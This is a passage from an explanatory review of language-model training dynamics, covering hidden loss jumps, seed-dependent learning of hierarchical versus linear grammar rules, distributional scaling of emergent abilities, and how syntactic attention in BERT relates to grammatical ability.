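Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four. To describe the clusters, they tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. In 22 of the 26 remaining directions, at least one cluster could be described using no more than two parts of speech. They refined the descriptions by reading the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre.

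One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France". A third cluster, in the same direction as the appositives, contained similar-looking noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. When the loss of either noun-phrase cluster fell, the loss of the other tended to rise by a smaller amount. This suggests that the model was learning to tell the two constructions apart and that progress on one temporarily hurt the other.

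POLCA also found a cluster for continuing nouns that span several tokens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found this skill too, but showed no jumps except very early in training. The POLCA clusters changed suddenly at various later times, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

### Can clustering find jumps in anything?

Enough S-curves added together can imitate any smooth falling curve, so a smooth curve cannot refute the view. The clusters also need checking, because POLCA's procedure could make random changes look like learning. For each direction, it discards the tokens whose loss rose, which on average are 47% of the tokens in arithmetic and 53% in English. If movement in some direction had no consistent effect, the loss would rise for about half of the tokens and fall for the rest by chance. Clustering only the tokens whose loss fell would still produce falling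 curves.

The test for hidden jumps has a similar weakness. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a cluster as having a hidden jump if its average break point comes after step 1,000, by which point the arithmetic model's overall loss has flattened. But the break formula returns a step for any curve, and the test sets no minimum size for the jump. If the formula picked steps at random from the 10,000-step run, nearly every cluster would pass.

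In a control with random directions, only 3% of clusters had a late break, compared with 36% for POLCA, so the results are not simply noise of this kind. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of POLCA's directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000 and could favour late changes. Random directions also produced a cluster that was 90% carries, so POLCA's success at isolating carrying comes more from splitting up the loss than from its choice of directions. These controls cover only arithmetic. For English, the figure of 22 directions out of 26 is hard to judge without knowing how often random groups of tokens would receive equally simple descriptions.

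Stronger tests of this view would make predictions that could fail. If Kangaslahti and colleagues have found real skills, runs with other seeds should produce the same clusters, and the jumps should remain short when researchers save checkpoints more often. Making carries rarer in the training data should delay the jump in carrying more than it delays simple addition. The parity networks already pass a version of this last test, since the frequency of a task affects when they learn it. Minniti and colleagues also recovered separate, step-like units from a transformer that learned to turn numerals into English words, but they have not tested their theory on natural language. They add that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

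### Number representations that form smoothly

The clearest evidence against the view would be a single, well-defined structure that forms gradually when measured directly. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a plausible case in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of web text and examined its embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token. The embeddings contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers measured the strength of these patterns and trained probes to recover the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder after dividing by 2 shows whether a number is odd or even, and the remainder after dividing by 10 is its last digit.

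Both measures rose smoothly throughout training. By the end, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 96 for odd and even numbers and 85 for last digits. Fu and colleagues contrast this with work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on small networks that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Those networks also formed periodic representations of numbers, but they showed grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the periodic mechanism had built up gradually before the networks' performance on new examples jumped.

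Model size alone does not determine whether learning is abrupt. When Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models only on three-digit addition, one of the two runs that used the AdamW training algorithm grokked and the other never learned to solve new problems. Neither run formed the periodic structure that would let a probe recover remainders, so the jump in ability did not depend on that structure.

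The smooth rise in the language model counts against the claim that everything is learned in jumps. A defender could reply that the measures average over 1,000 numbers, each of which might change suddenly at its own time. The structure also draws on several kinds of information, and the model might learn to use each kind suddenly. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in each text for numbers from other texts, the last-digit score dropped from 85 to 29. When they instead limited the model to two tokens of context, the score dropped to 41, and with 64 tokens it was 72. But this reply, like calling a smooth token polygenic, needs separate evidence, such as sudden changes in individual numbers that recur across seeds.

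The rank-one example suggests an explanation without hidden jumps. A plateau forms when the parts of a skill give one another almost no signal at the start, and the periodic patterns may avoid this problem. They appeared even when Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency. Word frequencies are among the first things a language model learns, so it has a signal for the patterns early in training. The explanation fits the probe results less well, because the probes performed at chance when the numbers were random, even though the patterns still appeared.

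## The view that each training run learns an ability or misses it by chance

Two models with the same design and training text can end up with different abilities if their random seeds differ. Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) use this to explain why some abilities seem to jump as models grow. They propose that near the model size where the jump appears, each run either learns the ability or misses it, and that the share of runs that learn it rises gradually with size. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they see a jump when one run happens to miss the ability and the next, slightly larger one happens to learn it.

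Chance here means only that nobody can predict a run's result from its random seed. Repeating the run with the same seed and software should give the same result. Some of the clearest examples come from a test of English grammar.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A learner who had seen only examples like this could infer either of two rules. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results when another clause comes between the subject and the main verb:

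| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Linear rule | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical rule | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Only the last sentence is grammatical English. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1971 that children always settle on the hierarchical rule, although they hear few sentences that rule out the linear one. This suggests that people have some inborn bias towards hierarchical rules.

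To find out whether a neural network has a similar bias, researchers train it on questions that fit both rules, then test it on statements where the rules differ. The score is the share of questions that begin with the correct auxiliary. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. The data contain four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"), so random guessing gives about 25%. The training set also includes a second task, copying statements. These can include statements like the one in the table, because copying does not reveal which auxiliary to move.

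### Learning the hierarchical rule late

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank concluded that transformers favour the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues argued that the models in such experiments had failed because researchers stopped training too soon, when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. When they continued training to 300,000 steps, the average score on the deciding sentences rose from below 40% to roughly 80–90% in models of the best depth. They called this delayed change "structural grokking".

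They also trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from two to ten layers, and counted how many runs eventually passed 80%. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. As training continued, every model's computations came to resemble the tree structure of the sentences more closely, whether or not the model learned the hierarchical rule, so the failures did not come from a lack of grammatical structure inside the network. The models whose computations were the most tree-like overall generalised best.

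Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, pointed to the training objective instead. The earlier studies had trained models to predict only the question, given the statement. When Ahuja and colleagues trained models to predict every token of both sentences, the models learned hierarchical rules much more consistently, on this task and four others. Models trained with the other objectives usually failed even after the same 300,000 steps, so stopping training too soon cannot fully explain such failures.

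With the better objective, the average score for question formation was about 75% over five seeds. Some seeds reached 100% and others scored much lower, so the average does not describe a typical run.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the linear and hierarchical rules inside a single network by switching off attention heads and leaving all other weights unchanged. At step 15,000, one of their models scored 30% on the deciding sentences. With one selection of heads it scored 100%, and with another it scored 0% while still handling ordinary questions perfectly. In checkpoints from across training, a subnetwork for the linear rule first appeared at about step 6,000 and one for the hierarchical rule at about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Both usually remained until the end of training. The same procedure found neither subnetwork in untrained networks, so the selection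 of heads did not create the rules.

With 10,000 added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, no subnetwork for the linear rule formed. Models therefore seem to keep both rules because the data is ambiguous, and a run's score depends on which rule dominates.

### How data affect the choice of rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, asked which sentences lead a model to learn each rule, and distinguished two kinds. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs that do wait, the extra clause comes at the end. A model can match subject and verb in a right-branching sentence from neighbouring words, but a clause embedded between them can be any length, so tracking the sentence's structure becomes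 more efficient.

One experiment varied only the copied statements, keeping the questions the same, and trained 50 seeds on each version. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements included no centre-embedded sentences, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded. Since the questions never changed, the models must have applied what they learned from copying to a different task. In a second test, models that changed verbs from past to present tense also behaved more hierarchically as the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%.

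Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome less predictable. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable and almost identical across seeds, but accuracy on the deciding sentences swung up and down in some runs. To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculated

total variation = average of |A(t) − A(t−1)|

where A(t) is the score at checkpoint t. A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 such intervals. If its score climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there, its total variation is only 0.7 percentage points, so a run with a single clean jump counts as stable. If its score moves by 30 points between most checkpoints, its total variation is close to 30.

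Whatever the mixture, the stable runs ended at about 100% or about 0%. Small changes in the data had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made runs much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Runs trained on 99% right-branching statements all learned the linear rule, but runs trained only on right-branching statements ended at about 25%, as if they had learned neither rule.

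Qin and colleagues explain that last result by the diversity of the sentences, which they measure by counting distinct syntax trees. Two sentences have the same tree if one can become the other by swapping words, as with "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples". With centre-embedded statements, they found three ranges:

| Distinct trees among copied statements | Typical result |
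|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | stable training, but the model memorises particular structures |
| 5 to 20 | scores swing during training and differ between seeds |
| 50 or more | stable training and the hierarchical rule |

A model trained on sentences with only one syntax tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that tree or a similar one, and answered at random on the rest. The diversity of trees in the training data therefore determines whether a model learns a general rule, and the mixture of sentence types affects which rule it learns.

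Whatever the seed, every run on the original data learned the linear rule first, as shown by its score of 0% on the deciding sentences shortly after its training loss levelled off. The runs differed in whether and when the hierarchical rule replaced the linear one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that final scores form two clear clusters only after they exclude the unstable runs. Oscillation is a third outcome besides learning the rule and missing it, and an oscillating run's final score depends partly on when training stops.

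### Can the network's internals reveal which rule it learned?

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 question-formation models that differed almost only in their random seeds. All 79 were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into a linear group and a hierarchical group on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Li and colleagues then tried to predict a model's group from its attention patterns on familiar sentences. They looked for an attention head that focuses on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model begins the question, and found one in 59 models.

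Of the models with such a head, 76% leaned towards the hierarchical rule, and 85% of the models that leaned that way had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models were hierarchical, so guessing "hierarchical" for every model would be right 67% of the time. The head's absence is more informative, since only about 40% of models without it were hierarchical. Disabling the head left the models' behaviour almost unchanged, so the head is a sign of the rule but does not carry it out. The evidence also comes from finished models, so it does not show that anyone could have predicted the outcome before training.

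The same study trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of brackets were valid, again with two rules that fit the training data. One-layer models never learned the rule that requires proper nesting. Deeper models could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. Only 53% of the models settled permanently below 20% or above 80% on the strings where the two rules disagree, so the results give limited support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that following a rule is all-or-nothing.

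### How a gradual change in the odds can look like a jump

In question formation, a run that misses the hierarchical rule has usually learned another rule that fits the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues extend the idea to abilities that small models simply lack. Suppose that a run scores 90% if it learns an ability and 2% if it does not, and that s is the share of runs that learn it. The average score over many runs is then

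mean = 90s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 88s

If the success rate rises steadily over four model sizes, the scores are:

| Model size | Success rate | Mean score | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The mean rises by about 18 points with each increase in size, but the median jumps from 2% to 90% between the second and third sizes. No run scores near the mean at any size.

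If many laboratories each trained one model of every size, about 54% of them would see a single clean jump. The jump would come between the first and second sizes in 15% of laboratories, between the second and third in 23%, and between the third and fourth in 15%. About 4% would see every model succeed, and another 4% would see every model fail. In the remaining 39%, some larger model would lack an ability that a smaller one had. The chance view therefore predicts reversals as well as jumps, and Zhao and colleagues note that scores on some BIG-Bench tasks do go up and down as models grow.

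*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes how single runs misled its authors. They were studying grokking in networks with 12,000 parameters, and their first runs suggested a hard limit on what the networks could learn, an effect of the number of processor threads, and an effect of using a graphics processor. When they trained ten or more seeds for each comparison, all three turned out to be differences between seeds.

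### Addition with 200 seeds at each size

In their largest experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The numbers included markers for the digit positions, and the models wrote each answer starting from the last digit. The researchers tested the models on 40-digit numbers, longer than any in training, and scored answers by exact match. They trained 200 models with different random seeds at each size, first varying the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer in six-layer models, then the depth from 1 to 12 layers with eight heads per layer.

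At many sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the mean rose more gradually, as did the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score among those runs. The one exception was the step from two layers to three.

Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models of each size on their counting task, each with a different random seed. They then plotted score against size for each seed number. Some curves were almost straight and others had a single large jump, even though all models of a given size had the same data and settings. A larger network needs a different set of initial weights, so sharing a seed number doesn't link models of different sizes. Each curve is a series of unrelated draws, like the results from a laboratory that trained one model at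 each size.

The counting experiments also included a case where larger models did worse. When the experimenters widened a four-layer model, its mean score across runs first fell and then recovered. The average among runs that scored above 50% rose throughout, so the mean fell only because fewer runs learned the method.

An early version of the work, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), reported that adding layers makes success more likely and adding width makes successful models better. The counting results do not fit this distinction, because width also changed the success rate there.

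### Are the clusters an effect of strict scoring?

A defender of the metric view could object that exact match creates the two clusters. Suppose success depends on one difficult digit, and the probability a model gives to the correct digit varies between seeds from 40% to 60%, with most near 50%. If the model always writes its most probable digit and only one other digit is likely, exact match would make a single cluster of similar models look like two, because runs just above 50% would get nearly every answer right and runs just below 50% would get nearly every answer wrong.

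Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models by the loss on each answer's worst token. In the example, that loss would range from 0.92 down to 0.51 with no gap. In the real results, two clusters remained at the sizes where exact match had shown them most clearly. The clusters also appeared when models were scored by the lowest probability they gave to any correct token. The evidence from counting was weaker, because the failed runs' losses formed a long tail rather than a compact cluster.

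Two runs can predict text about equally well and still differ completely on one ability. Across 80 runs of a language model, the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the clusters did not arise just because some runs trained badly overall.

### The minimum capacity

Although the success rate mostly rose gradually, the first successes appeared abruptly. In the addition experiment, every run was in the failing cluster until the models reached three layers, or two heads per layer. From then on, the runs formed two clusters, one failing and one successful. There was no intermediate size at which all the runs scored a little better than before.

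To measure the change, Zhao and colleagues compared the scores at each size with those of the largest models, using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far one would have to move the scores in one distribution to turn it into the other. If successes always score 90% and failures 2%, the version they used is

distance = 88 × √(difference in success rate)

If every run of the largest model succeeds, its distance from a smaller model is 88 when none of the smaller model's runs succeed, 68 when 40% do and 39 when 80% do. In the real data, the distance fell sharply at three layers or two heads, then changed gradually, even at the size where the most common score jumped.

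Zhao and colleagues define the minimum capacity for the task as the point where the second cluster appears. Someone who had trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high, at the size where most runs succeed.

The onset may be less definite than the experiment makes it look, for two reasons. First, layers come in whole numbers, so any change between two and three layers has to appear as a step. Second, when none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so a smaller model might be able to represent the method but almost never learn it. The evidence of a real limit is stronger for one-layer models on counting tasks, because no amount of extra width helped.

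### MMLU with a partly reset model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to create variation. They took Qwen2.5, a family of finished models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output head with random numbers. Then they trained the whole network again on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture with the half-billion-parameter model:

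| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all around 25% or above |

The version with 1.5 billion parameters had no failing cluster when the share of MMLU questions was 10%, but it too produced two clusters when the share was smaller.

The clusters in the smaller model remained when runs were scored by their loss on the correct answer. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave a probability below 0.1% that a single cluster would produce such a pattern by chance. In some conditions, runs that all had accuracy close to zero even formed separate clusters when scored by loss, which is the opposite of what the metric view would lead us to expect.

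A model that picks one of the four letters at random scores 25%, so a model that scores near 0% must be failing to give a valid letter at all. The experiment therefore shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns the format of the test, but the two clusters do not separate models that know the answers from models that don't. Du and colleagues found a different jump on MMLU, where their models were already at 25% before the threshold and rose from there.

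The comparison between the two model sizes is also flawed because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. The extra training may account for part of the larger model's greater reliability.

### Question formation with 80 seeds

The final experiment tested grammar again, using models trained from scratch for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in Qin and colleagues' study. When the models had six layers and 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. A dip test on the loss confirmed that the runs formed two clusters. Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some runs learned the linear rule.

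The scores of three-layer models trained on the 90% mixture instead formed one cluster around 70%, and few of these models reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a lack of capacity to learn either rule consistently. Larger models nearly always followed a rule, but which rule they followed still depended on the seed.

One result does not fit the idea that averages change gradually even when individual results jump. The mean score jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10%. Runs at that mixture still formed two clusters, so chance still mattered for each run, but the success rate had changed almost as abruptly as a single run's result would. The chance view describes this jump but does not explain it, unless mixtures just below 10% turn out to have intermediate success rates.

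### What the view accepts and denies

The chance view shares with the threshold view the claims that jumps are real differences in what models can do and that some models are too small to learn a task at all. But on the chance view, the size at which one series of models jumps need not be the size that the ability requires. The chance view also shares with the metric view the claim that a smooth change underlies a jump, but the pattern that changes smoothly is the success rate across runs, not the quality of each model. If so, a continuous metric will not always smooth out the jump.

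These differences give the views different predictions about what happens if researchers train many seeds at each size around a jump and score them all with a continuous metric:

| View | Expected scores |
|---|---|
| Threshold of scale | one low cluster below the critical size and one high cluster above it |
| Choice of metric | one cluster that moves steadily upwards |
| Chance | two clusters, with more runs in the higher one as size increases |

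The addition experiment matches the third row at most sizes and the first row at the minimum capacity. The chance view is compatible with smooth progress being the sum of many small jumps, because chance could decide which small skills a run learns as well as which large ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also gives chance a role in when an ability appears during a run. Forecasting a larger model's abilities would also require estimating both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

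### Does chance matter in large models?

The experiments that show clusters most clearly used small models and artificial tasks. The grammar data have a vocabulary of about 70 words and fit two rules equally well by design. Natural text seldom fits two rules so equally, and it offers more than two options. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained models on speech addressed to children and gave them the question test. Their behaviour varied considerably with the pair of auxiliaries in the sentence, which suggests that they had partly learned habits about individual words instead of either general rule.

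The Qwen experiment used real language models, but all of its runs started from the same trained weights in every layer below the reset one, so it could not show how much those layers would have differed if each model had trained from scratch. It also used far more multiple-choice questions than ordinary training text contains. The experiment is good evidence that clusters can occur in a language model, but poor evidence about how often they occur in normal training.

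The best direct test comes from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. Zhao and colleagues cite this study as a sign that scores can vary widely even in larger models, but most of the differences it found were small. Across 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. A benchmark on which successful runs score 90% and failed runs 2% would have a standard deviation of

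88 × √(s(1 − s))

which is 35 points at a success rate of 20%, and still 19 points at 5%. So none of these benchmarks as a whole split the ten runs into such widely separated groups. Ten runs could easily miss a rare failure, however. If 5% of runs failed, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time.

Runs can also have similar average scores even if chance decides which skills each one learns. Suppose a test covers 100 independent skills, each worth one point, and every run has a 50% chance of learning each skill. The standard deviation of the total score across runs is then only 5 points. With 10,000 skills sharing the same 100 points, it is 0.5. The PolyPythias runs show some sign of this, since their average scores were similar but they often got different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues, who created the runs, nonetheless concluded that language modelling is largely stable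 across seeds, with some exceptions.

Other results from larger models are mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary models with 3 billion parameters differed by only 1.6 points on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. But the BLiMP score is an average over 67 kinds of sentence pair, so the models could differ more on a single construction. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when all saw the data in the same order. Their results on text prediction and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, varied relatively little. Large differences alone do not show that the runs form two clusters.

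*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) does report two clusters of scores among AI agents given additional training. On the hardest setting, four of ten runs scored about 0.09 and the other six about 0.80. The dip test gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with so few runs. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation. More came from which examples the agents happened to train on, and from differences between runs that could not be attributed to any single source.

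Madaan and colleagues' experiment did not reach the jump on MMLU, which matters most for this dispute. After 210 billion tokens, all their 7-billion-parameter models were still close to 25%. When they had to score the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter, they averaged 37%, so they already had some of the knowledge but could not yet express it in the standard format. Learning to answer by letter may therefore be a large part of the jump, which makes the format clusters in the Qwen experiment more relevant than they first appear. A single 13-billion-parameter model did make the jump, at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric.

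Nobody can tell from that one run whether a run with another seed would have jumped at the same point, much later or not at all. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training ten such models to 800 billion tokens would take about seven times the compute of the ten smaller runs.

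## Whether new internal structure causes new grammatical ability

When a model's test score jumps, the model may have acquired a new internal mechanism, or it may have improved steadily under a strict scoring rule. One way to tell is to look for an internal change before the jump and then interfere with it. Using this approach in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues found that BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations shortly before its English grammar improves, and that penalising this specialisation during training lowers its grammar scores.

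### Reading grammar from attention heads

UAS is the share of words whose grammatical parent the attention heads identify. To get one head's guess for a word, Chen and colleagues look at the attention between that word and every other word in the sentence, in both directions, and pick the word with the largest weight. Here are invented weights for "Tim" in "The cats annoy Tim":

| Candidate | Attention from "Tim" | Attention to "Tim" | Larger of the two |
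|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| cats | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| annoy | 0.30 | 0.55 | **0.55** |

This head correctly picks "annoy". BERT splits rare words into several tokens, so Chen and colleagues add up the attention a word's tokens receive and average the attention they give. They use 1,000 annotated documents from the Wall Street Journal to choose the best head for each relation type.

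A weakness of this measure is that many words stand right next to their parents, so a head that always attends to the following word would find the parent of "The" in "The cats" without any knowledge of grammar. Choosing the best of BERT's 144 heads for each relation also raises the score. UAS in the finished MultiBERTs is still only about 38% to 46%. A rise in UAS is good evidence that heads have specialised, but part of what they have learned may be distance rather than grammar.

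### Two jumps in quick succession

Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times with different seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training. UAS jumped at the start of this stretch and then levelled off. As the loss kept falling, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply. Chen and colleagues call the jump in UAS the "structure onset" and the upturn in BLiMP accuracy the "capabilities onset".

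GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and researchers train the model a little further on each task before testing it. Scores on most GLUE tasks jumped at the structure onset. Accuracy dropped on a few BLiMP tests at the structure onset, but it improved clearly on most BLiMP tests at the capabilities onset.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of BERT's internal states, which is roughly the number of independent ways the states vary between texts. This dimension fell for most of training but rose between the two onsets. They interpret the rise as a short phase in which the model takes in information quickly, before it returns to compressing what it has learned. A second measure of complexity, based on how steeply the loss changes with the weights, also rose sharply in this period. Neither measure is specific to grammar, so they cannot show what the model was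 learning, but they are evidence that its internal states were changing as well as its scores.

Syntactic attention appears before grammatical ability, which is consistent with the idea that it makes the ability possible. But many things change early in training, and one change can come before another without causing it.

### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

Switching off the syntactic heads in a finished model would not show whether the model needed them to learn grammar. The rest of the network may have adapted to those heads, so that removing them causes damage even if the model could have learned grammar without them. Or the model may have needed them early in training but not at the end. Chen and colleagues cite a similar case in image recognition, where networks needed neurons that respond to a single class of object, but only for a short time early in training.

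They therefore intervened during training, by adding a term to the loss:

L = (prediction loss) + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of words i and j in which one is the grammatical parent of the other. The score γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head of any layer, plus the largest from j to i. Since training lowers L, a positive λ discourages attention between grammatically related words and a negative λ encourages it. An automatic parser, spaCy, supplied the grammatical relations for the Wikipedia part of the training text.

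For "cats" and "annoy", suppose that the largest weights in the two directions are 0.5 and 0.4, so γ is 0.9. With λ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for suppression, this pair adds only 0.0009 to the loss. But a passage of 512 tokens may contain 400 such pairs. If their average γ is 0.8, the total penalty is 0.32, which is large enough to influence training strongly when the prediction loss is around 2.

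They trained an ordinary model, one with syntactic attention promoted throughout, one with it suppressed throughout, and one with it suppressed for only the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss here is the prediction loss, and lower is better:

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss at step 300,000 | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
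| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Under constant suppression, the model showed no clear structure onset or capabilities onset, and its BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000 was seven points lower than the ordinary model's. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. But the suppressed model still did better than chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually learned other ways to handle some of the same constructions. In the original BLiMP study, even a model that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 61%. "Necessary" is therefore too strong for grammar as a whole, but it may be right for constructions that cannot be judged from local word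 patterns.

The results at step 300,000 are evidence that the suppressed model's poor grammar was not simply due to its being a worse model. By then, its loss was 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary model's at step 100,000, and the two models' GLUE scores were within a point of each other. But the suppressed model did much worse on BLiMP, which tests grammar, scoring 0.62 compared with the ordinary model's 0.74. This gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence from three runs of each model.

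Promoting syntactic attention had the opposite effect. It improved the loss early in training, but the model ended up far worse than the ordinary model at predicting words and at GLUE, while its BLiMP score was as good or slightly better. Giving a model more syntactic attention than it would develop by itself therefore improves its grammar little or not at all, and makes it much worse at other tasks.

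### A competing way to predict words

In the suppressed model, the loss first fell steeply at about step 6,000, long before the ordinary model's main drop. Chen and colleagues infer that the model was learning another way to predict words, which syntactic attention normally holds back. They call this early drop the "alternative strategy onset".

They think the alternative strategy uses words from anywhere in the passage and depends little on grammar or distance. For example, "vet", "fur" and "litter" make "cat" a likely guess for a missing word wherever they appear in the passage. To test this, they cut segments of various lengths from 1,000 documents, masked one token in each, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct token. The suppressed model began to improve on the longest segments at about the time its loss first dropped, then improved on progressively shorter ones.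 It also attended less to nearby words than the ordinary model did.

The description is plausible but incomplete. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the suppressed model's attention was more or less concentrated than the ordinary model's, and they note that attention weights don't reliably show what a model uses. The segment test offers some support for the view that smooth progress is the sum of many small jumps. After step 6,000, the suppressed model's overall loss fell gradually, but its performance at different context lengths jumped at different times.

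Competing strategies can also help each other. In the BERT experiment, the model trained under suppression for its first 3,000 steps went on to form syntactic attention earlier and more sharply than the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the associations it learned during those steps gave it better material for learning grammar.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced such a case in two-layer transformers trained to label handwritten characters. Each input showed two labelled characters and then a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The networks first learned to find the matching character and copy its label. Later they switched to using labels memorized during training, but this worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the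 input.

Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels to test which strategy a network used. A network that copies the label from the matching character gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. The networks gave the swapped label earlier in training and the original label later, so the memory strategy replaced the copying strategy.

Yet both strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer, and only the first layer changed its role. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks' behavior barely changed at any checkpoint after the initial jump. They also found that copying could not emerge quickly by itself in this setting. It depended on second-layer heads that formed as the slower memory strategy developed. Nobody has shown that syntactic attention and its rival in BERT share parts in this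 way, but the result is a reason not to assume that they only compete.

### When the suppression ends

Chen and colleagues also varied the step at which they removed the penalty. The effect depended on whether the alternative strategy had already appeared:

| Penalty removed | Later syntactic attention | Quality of the model |
|---|---|---|
| At step 3,000 | jumps earlier and further than usual | lowest loss at step 100,000 |
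| During the change near step 6,000 | weakened | worst on loss, GLUE and BLiMP |
| Well after that change | no clear jump | worse than ordinary, but less damaged than in the row above |

Chen and colleagues also compared the models exactly 50,000 steps after release, because a model released later has had less time to train without the penalty, which might explain why it does worse. The pattern was the same. They conclude that the middle of a jump is the worst time to change the training objective. The reason is unclear, but it cannot be the total amount of suppression, because models released in the middle of the jump did worse than those that spent the longest under the penalty.

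Brief suppression lowered the loss at step 100,000 only slightly, from 1.77 to 1.75, and the differences in GLUE and BLiMP scores were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues had picked step 3,000 because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, and picking the best of several settings tends to exaggerate its advantage. By step 300,000, the advantage had disappeared. The early suppression still had some effect, since the two kinds of model differed slightly more in their predictions than two ordinary runs with different seeds.

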